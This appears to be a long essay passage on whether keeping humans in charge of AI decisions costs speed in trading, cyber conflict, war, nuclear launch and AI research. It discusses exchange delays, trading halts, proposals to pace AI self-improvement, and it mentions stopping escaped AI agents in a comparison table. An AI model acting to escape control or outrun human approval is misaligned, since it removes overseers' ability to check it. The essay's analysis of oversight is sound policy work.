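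Judge Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that IEX's own computers receive prices from other exchanges without the delay. In the example, the new price reaches them after about 200 microseconds, which leaves them roughly 350 microseconds to cancel or correct the old quote before anyone can buy at that price. Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the coil's delay is slightly longer than the longest of those trips.

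### A stale quote in a batch auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, the *frequent batch auction*, in their 2015 paper on the trading arms race. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, for example of a tenth of a second, and treats all orders that arrive within an interval as simultaneous. It keeps the orders hidden until the interval ends, then finds the one price at which supply meets demand and executes all the batch's trades at that price.

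Suppose the London market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.02 when they become worth £10.05. In continuous trading, the first firm to respond buys them and gains £30. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. Being 10 microseconds slower than its rival matters only if the price jumps so late that the rival meets the deadline and the market maker misses it. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens in one jump out of 10,000.

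Even a market maker who misses the deadline may lose nothing. If two firms each want all 1,000 shares, neither can win by being early, so they have to outbid each other until the price is close to £10.05.

| Trading rule | Price paid for the old quote | Market maker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading, buyer arrives first | £10.02 | £30 |
| IEX, quote corrected in time | No sale at the old price | None |
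| Batch auction, market maker withdraws in time | No sale | None |
| Batch auction, market maker too late, several buyers | About £10.05 | Almost none |
| Batch auction, market maker too late, one buyer | £10.02 | £30 |

The last row shows that the auction depends on competition. If only one firm notices the jump, it can still buy cheaply.

### When exchanges stop trading

A *trading halt* is a stop in trading set off by a large price move. The main American rules are:

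| Trigger | Length of halt |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes, all shares |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| A large company's share stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% either side of its recent average price | 5 minutes, that share only |

The 7% and 13% rules do not apply after 3:25 p.m., and smaller companies have wider bands. Halted shares normally reopen with an auction, so the fastest firm gains little by getting its order in first.

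The crash of 6 May 2010 led to most of these rules. That afternoon an investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed by trading volume and ignored the price. According to the joint investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator, high-frequency firms then passed contracts quickly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

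At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. Hardly anyone can work out in five seconds why a market is collapsing, so the pause probably helped by interrupting automatic selling and letting buy orders build up. Nobody can show that prices would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing makes it likely that it had some effect.

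Individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Many trading firms' programs were set to stop trading when prices moved too far, which removed buyers while others were still selling. Some shares changed hands for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A halt by the exchange avoids this problem because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time.

The market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

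| Date | Time of the 7% fall | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which the halt began. But its losses never reached 13%, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The group was judging its own industry's system, and there was no similar market without halts to compare against.

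Critics of halts worry most that people will rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. China had a clear case in January 2016, under a new rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, in its first week. Hui Chen and colleagues later showed in a theoretical model that an approaching halt can itself lower prices and increase volatility. The American working group found no significant effect of this kind in 2020, perhaps because the two American limits are six percentage points apart, while China's were two.

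### Whether slower markets are cheaper

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market without races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They calculated this from the cost of the London races, not from data on an exchange that had changed its rules, and investors would get the full saving only if market makers passed all of it on.

Taiwan made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, when its stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. The switch came in one of the most turbulent months in the history of share markets, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after is weak evidence of its effect. Five seconds is also 50 times as long as the interval in the example above.

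Some evidence on delays comes from Canada, where in 2015 Toronto's Alpha exchange imposed a delay of one to three milliseconds on most orders that accepted a quote, while market makers could still change their quotes at once. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that Alpha's market makers lost less to fast traders but that trading became more expensive across the Canadian market. Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada found no evidence of a change in market-wide trading costs. Neither result suggests that delays greatly reduce trading costs, though a delay on one exchange is a poor guide to what would happen if every exchange had one.

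There is stronger evidence that IEX's method catches the right trades. Rosenbaum cites a finding that 24% of the trading on IEX took place during the 0.007% of the day (less than two seconds out of six and a half hours) when its software was predicting a price change. Ordinary investors could hardly have timed so many orders so precisely by chance.

### Does a delay favour some traders?

Exempting one group from a delay gives that group an advantage. When IEX applied to become an exchange, it first planned to let its own order-forwarding system bypass its 350-microsecond delay. It then redesigned the system to face the same delay as outside brokers. The SEC received 474 comments on the application before approving it in 2016. According to the law firm Katten, SEC staff reasoned that traders already experienced delays of up to a millisecond when sending orders between exchanges, so IEX's delay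 made no important difference. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange operator, Cboe, to delay only orders that accept a quote.

In September 2025 the SEC let IEX use its method for options, which are contracts that give a right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, so one change in a share price can force a market maker to update thousands of quotes. One firm told the SEC that it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses on outdated quotes. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

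Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of American trading in share options, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. Its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026)). Market makers can choose to have IEX correct their quotes, in which case a buyer who wanted the displayed price doesn't get it. Citadel also said that ordinary orders might cluster at the moments when IEX corrects quotes. The judges thought such clustering was possible but saw no evidence of it, and they ruled for the SEC on 29 May 2026.

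The ruling allowed the options exchange to open later in the year. It is only limited evidence that the method will work, because the judges asked whether the SEC had been reasonable, not whether it was right. *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that they deferred to the agency on both whether the problem existed and whether the solution would work. Both sides also had money at stake, because Citadel is among the fastest firms and many of IEX's supporters are slower market makers.

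### Who gets time to decide

A person's reaction time of 200 milliseconds is about 570 times as long as IEX's delay. The coil therefore makes a program that takes 210 microseconds as good as one that takes 200, but an advice-only actor who needs ten seconds to approve a trade still cannot win the race. If an auction ran every tenth of a second, 100 auctions would pass in those ten seconds. The auctions would still reduce the advice-only actor's losses, because competing buyers would bid up the price of any outdated quote it had left on the exchange.

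A fifteen-minute market-wide halt is long enough for an AI adviser to analyse the situation and for a person to approve its recommendation. Taking five minutes to approve a trade doesn't put the adviser's user at a disadvantage to a rival's agent if neither can trade until the halt ends. But an advice-only actor can't plan its business around halts. The market-wide rule had stopped trading on only one day before 2020, in October 1997, and the four halts in March 2020 lasted one hour in total. Halts in single shares are more common, but a five-minute halt leaves little time to review anything complicated.

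### What a shared slowdown needs

All of these devices depend on every order passing through the exchange's own computer, which measures every delay by one clock and refuses orders during a halt. But traders who dislike the rules can trade elsewhere. IEX handles only about 3% of American share trading, which limits its effect on the races. In 2010 the five-second pause covered the whole market for that futures contract because it traded on only one exchange. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares on the same afternoon, orders could go to other exchanges.

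Cyber conflict has no common exchange, but a company can build delays into its own network. If a login page waits five seconds after each wrong password, an agent needs 83 minutes to try 1,000 passwords one after another on the same account. A bank can hold every first payment to a new account for a day, which gives staff time to check it even if an intruder has a valid password. Delays also make employees and customers wait, so they suit rare and dangerous actions better than everyday ones.

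In war, no authority can refuse an enemy's missile launch. Governments can at most agree on limits beforehand, as the American and Chinese presidents did in November 2024 when they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and inspections would show little about many weapons. A Patriot battery, for example, looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode, and its crew can switch modes after the inspectors leave.

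### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece (2026)). They asked the government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that governments have them ready if they need them. The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so there is no pause to enforce yet.

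They appealed to a government because a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. The United States has already held models back. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But restricting a release does little to slow automated research, because a company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

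In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

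Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost with commentary, adds that a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period.

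The waiting period is closer to a trading halt than to a speed bump, since it gives people weeks to study a model. It also sets a minimum time per generation. With a 60-day wait, a laboratory could build at most six generations a year, however fast its agents became.

An advice-only laboratory would benefit most if AI research accelerated sharply. In the earlier example, approvals added a month to each generation while the rest of the work kept getting faster. If both laboratories also had to wait, the advice-only one would take this much longer than its rival:

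| Shared wait per generation | First generation | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 62% |
| 14 days | 8% | 48% |
| 60 days | 7% | 28% |
| 90 days | 7% | 22% |

These figures hold only if all progress stops during the wait. The rival's agents could keep working with older models, so the advice-only laboratory would gain less.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, and six such waits add up to only 12 weeks. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the legal limit on other grounds. He argues, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that rules written for large laboratories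 would protect them from newcomers.

Enforcement would be much harder than on an exchange. A regulator would have to establish when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier, and whether a given experiment counted as safety research. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic now decides all of this for itself and that outsiders can't check the dates. Evaluators inside the company could inspect its records, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

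According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested that laboratories publish the perplexity of their models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. The figures would be comparable only if every laboratory tested on the same text, and they would miss any improvement from later training, where models learn much of their skill as agents.

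A law passed by Congress would also bind only American laboratories. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 60-day wait delayed them by the full 60 days and Chinese laboratories did not wait, that lead would be gone after three to six generations. Agreement between the two governments looks unlikely for now. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

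Advanced chips may be the best point of control, because few companies can make them and governments can block their sale. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei supports restricting China's access to them, but to preserve the American lead rather than to slow both sides equally. Export controls also can't stop a laboratory from using chips it already has.

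## Which contests reaction speed decides

A rule that slows everyone helps an advice-only actor only if the delay is longer than a human decision. No authority can impose such a rule in most military and cyber contests, so the result there depends on other features of the contest. Five questions account for most of the results so far:

1. Is the response window shorter than a human decision?
2. Does the first to act take everything?
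3. Can people prepare the response in advance?
4. Do small delays add up?
5. Can an authority slow everyone down?

The table gives the answers for a person who approves each action. A human decision here means the time that person needs to read a recommendation and accept or reject it. Some cases have more than one row because they included very different contests.

| Contest | Window too short? | First takes all? | Can people prepare? | Do delays add up? | Can an authority slow it? |
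|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trading races | Yes | Yes | Yes | One is enough | Yes |
| Knight's market making | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bargaining for chips | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Campus hacking contest | No | No | Partly | Slightly | Yes |
| Three-minute chess | No | No | Openings only | Yes | Yes |
| Correspondence chess | No | No | Openings only | No | Yes |
| Dota 2 and StarCraft II | Yes, in battles | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
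| First minutes of a network intrusion | Often | No | Yes, for known signs | Yes | No |
| Planned air strikes | Only for moving targets | No | Partly | Slightly | No |
| Missile attack on a ship | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gun fight between jets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attack drones under jamming | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI research at the laboratories | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Not yet |
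| Stopping escaped AI agents | Sometimes | No | Yes | Slightly | Not yet |
| Trading around a 15-minute halt | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Advice-only actors do worst when there is too little time for a person to react and nobody can prepare the response in advance, as in a gun fight between jets. When people can prepare, they can leave the fast response to ordinary software, as navies do against missiles. When there is more time to react, the main danger is that delays add up, as they would at a laboratory with 30,000 agents.

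### Cases that fit badly

Human control needs a working connection as well as enough time, and none of the five questions covers the connection. The operator of a jammed drone, for example, has enough time to steer it but no radio link.

Agents did well in the bargaining game and the hacking contest, although neither had short windows for acting. They succeeded because of the quality of their decisions and the amount of work they did, so an advice-only actor may be unable to win even a slow contest.

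Knight Capital was fast and still failed, though its failure did little to help slower traders. AI research is the hardest contest to classify. The first laboratory to reach a new level gains a few months of sales if laboratories keep overtaking one another, but it might take nearly everything if AI progress starts to accelerate itself.

### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Leaders who receive a warning of a nuclear attack have only minutes to respond. They could wait to see whether warheads land, but by then they might have lost many of their own missiles. This risk is the argument for *launch on warning*, which means firing before the attack arrives.

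By the five questions, a state has good reasons to automate this decision. A person barely has time to decide, striking first could bring a large advantage, engineers could build an automatic response, and no authority can slow both sides down. But Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

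The main reason for their caution is the harm a mistake could do, which the five questions also leave out. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the satellites were new and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the story in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later put the chance of a real attack at 50%. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

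A 50% chance of a real attack is far too low to justify a launch under the rule for isolating computers without approval. If a mistaken launch would do 100 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, the alarm must be more than 99% likely to be real. A single alarm is much weaker evidence than that. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and the system gives one false alarm every ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms would then be real, even if it never missed an attack. These numbers are invented, but false alarms have been more common than nuclear attacks.

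Petrov's good judgement on one night doesn't prove that people are reliable. A program could also have checked the satellite data against the radar data, if its designers had thought of it. But designers would have to train an AI system on simulated attacks, because they have no real ones. They could not be sure how it would treat an unfamiliar false alarm.

Submarines give some states another reason to wait. A state whose submarines are likely to survive any first strike can retaliate hours later, so waiting does much less harm. Horowitz therefore expects the least secure nuclear states to find automation most tempting, and names North Korea and possibly Pakistan. Autocrats may also distrust the soldiers who would have to carry out a launch order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly doubts that every nuclear power would leave the decision to humans, particularly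 a weaker one that was losing ground.

The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation with a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Such a system might help leaders wait before retaliating, since killing them would no longer prevent retaliation. It would also make a false alarm far more dangerous if communications with the General Staff failed at the same time.

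In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use, the first time the United States and China had done so jointly, according to an official briefing published by The American Presidency Project. This required little sacrifice, since Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand the decision to AI (Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). A president who has two minutes to accept a computer's assessment is still formally in control, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from a Swedish peace research institute, finds no shared definition of "human control".

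Scharre argues that the United States should keep people in charge of launch decisions whatever its rivals do, because automating those decisions would be unwise. This problem is easier than pacing AI development because a state that keeps its launch decision slow protects itself from its own false alarms, even if its rival does not do the same.

AI advice could make the decision safer without automating it. If a warning leaves ten minutes and analysts need four to assess it, the leader has six to decide. Software that cut the assessment to one minute would give the leader nine. Scharre suggests asking an AI system to make the case that an alarm is false, for example by checking whether somebody has loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket.

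### Wars that last for years

In a long war, people have weeks or months to decide which factory to expand or which ally to approach. A government that spends an extra day approving a two-year production plan loses about 0.1% of that time. Judged by the five questions, an advice-only actor should do well, unless its rival's agents can also handle far more contracts and shipments.

Many countries that opened a war with a successful surprise attack still lost it. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships at Pearl Harbor. The United States then built roughly four times as many aircraft as Japan and won in 1945. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, destroyed well over 1,000 Soviet aircraft on the first day, and took about three million prisoners by the end of the year. The Soviet Union then built more tanks and aircraft than Germany and captured Berlin.

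A surprise attack can also win a war quickly. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours and won the war in six days. Both victories depended on slow preparation. German staff had spent the winter rewriting their plan, and Israeli pilots had practised their attack for years. These examples are famous rather than representative, so they don't show how often surprise attacks succeed.

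A simple calculation shows why time matters so much to the side that loses the opening. Suppose each side has 100 aircraft and a surprise attack destroys 60 of the defender's. The defender builds 10 a month and the attacker 4. If neither loses any more, the defender catches up after

60 / (10 − 4) = 10 months.

The United States had an ocean between it and Japan, and so had the time to rebuild. France did not.

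Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows the risk of predicting a quick victory from the size of the forces. Scharre says he and many other analysts expected Russia to win within 30 days. He attributes their mistake to Ukraine's stronger morale, leadership and unity, which are hard to measure. The war instead became a contest over which side would accept more losses for longer.

### Boyd's decision cycle

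Much of the military case for speed comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting (the OODA loop). In his collected lecture slides, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he argued that the way to win is to operate at a faster tempo than the enemy. An enemy still responding to the last move when the next one comes acts on outdated information and eventually becomes confused. The idea still underlies American plans to link land, sea, air and space forces, according to *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption*.

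Boyd's examples include the German victory of 1940, American F-86 jets against MiG-15s in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. They are weak evidence that speed alone decides contests. Many American pilots in Korea were better trained than their opponents, and the raid took only about 90 minutes on the ground. Another popular example is the Soviet army's quick victory over Japan's forces in Manchuria in 1945, but *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* points out that the Japanese troops were undertrained and short of fuel and ammunition.

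Boyd's argument was also about more than speed. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, complains that people often reduce it to the claim that the shorter loop always wins. In his slides, Boyd praises Napoleon's early campaigns for their variety and deception as well as their speed, and contrasts them with Napoleon's later attacks on strong positions, which brought heavy losses. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on Boyd's ideas, describes a side that keeps the initiative despite a slower cycle because it understands its opponent better.

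Advice can be more useful than automation when understanding the situation matters more than speed. A commander whose adviser recognises a feint after ten minutes will do better than a rival whose agents spend those ten minutes attacking it. But understanding doesn't help a ship's crew who need one minute to respond to a missile 35 seconds away.

### Escalation that nobody chose

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which two sides' weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Suppose one side's drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and fires. The other side's drones fire back, and within a minute both have lost ships that neither government meant to attack. Stock exchanges can halt trading after a crash, but Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania,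 proposes using trading halts as a model for military AI. A navy could, for example, make its drones stop after ten shots until a person renewed their permission. If only one side did this, though, its drones might stop in the middle of an attack.

Physical limits make a flash war less likely outside computer networks. Scharre expects an exchange of missiles to take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days, however fast the software is. Leaders could often intervene between salvos. But he thinks a conflict in cyberspace could unfold in minutes.

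Horowitz describes a less direct danger, that a government afraid of losing a conventional war within hours may decide to launch nuclear weapons on warning or let local commanders launch them. He also sees reasons to doubt this, since military leaders want to keep control of their weapons and their nuclear plans already allow for conventional defeat. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on which effect is stronger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that shorter decision times could make hotlines between governments less useful, since a call takes minutes.

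Political pressure favours speed. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, urged the military to "accelerate like hell" in adopting AI. In a September 2026 essay for the Lowy Institute, *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Ved Shinde objects that deterrence depends on people who can see a crisis from the opponent's side and imagine what will happen next.

The essay discusses Horowitz's thought experiment about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. If the American ships blockading Cuba had been certain to fire automatically at any ship that crossed the line, the Soviet Union would have had to decide whether to start a war. In theory, that is a stronger deterrent than a captain who might hesitate. But Soviet leaders might have thought the automatic weapons were a bluff, and a technical fault could have started the shooting. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments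 in which automated nuclear threats may have been more credible because people had less control over them. Having less control would also make it harder to stop a mistake.

Shinde offers no evidence that AI could never learn to see an opponent's point of view. He also writes that the Maven system makes targeting ten times as fast without sacrificing judgement, which nobody has demonstrated. His point is stronger as an argument about having time to deliberate. President Kennedy took six days before he announced the blockade of Cuba, and several of his advisers had at first wanted air strikes.

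Boyd's advice applies to a dogfight, where a pilot wants the opponent to be confused. These warnings apply to a crisis that both governments want to end peacefully, where confusion is dangerous to both because each needs the other to understand what it is doing.

### When a fast defeat decides a slow contest

Winning every fast contest gives a rival a decisive advantage (a lead the slower side can't recover from) only if the wins take away something the slower side needs. Pension funds lose little by never winning a trading race, but Knight lost its independence because of 45 minutes of faulty trading.

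The same applies to the opening of a war. Scharre describes a first salvo that craters runways and blows up fuel depots before any aircraft can take off. In the example with 100 aircraft on each side, suppose the surprise attack also cuts the defender's production from 10 a month to 5. The defender then needs 60 months to catch up instead of 10, and will probably have lost the war by then.

A cyber strike on the planners does more harm in a short war than in a long one. If it shuts down their computers for a week, they lose about 1% of their planning time in a two-year war but half of it in a two-week war. Russian cyberattacks have taken down some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, according to Scharre, yet Ukraine fought on for years. An advice-only state can prepare for such a strike with spare communications, printed plans and standing orders for units that lose contact with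 headquarters. Without these, a state whose main strength is slow and careful planning could lose that strength in the first minutes of a war.

The most dangerous connection is between conventional and nuclear command systems. Horowitz warns that where they share computers or radio links, an attack meant to stop tanks could also cut off nuclear forces. The victim might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and launch while it still could. The *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, recommends giving commanders as much time as possible to check what has happened. The attacker therefore also benefits if the victim can decide slowly.

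A state that loses a slow contest can lose the fast ones as a result. It takes years to build interceptors, train crews and develop better AI, and a state that falls behind in these will have weaker advisers and weaker automatic defences when missiles arrive. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive could still retaliate after losing every other engagement, so even a large lead in AI might not be decisive against it. Most countries have no such weapons, and the ones that also lack a nuclear-armed ally would depend much more on surviving the first few days.
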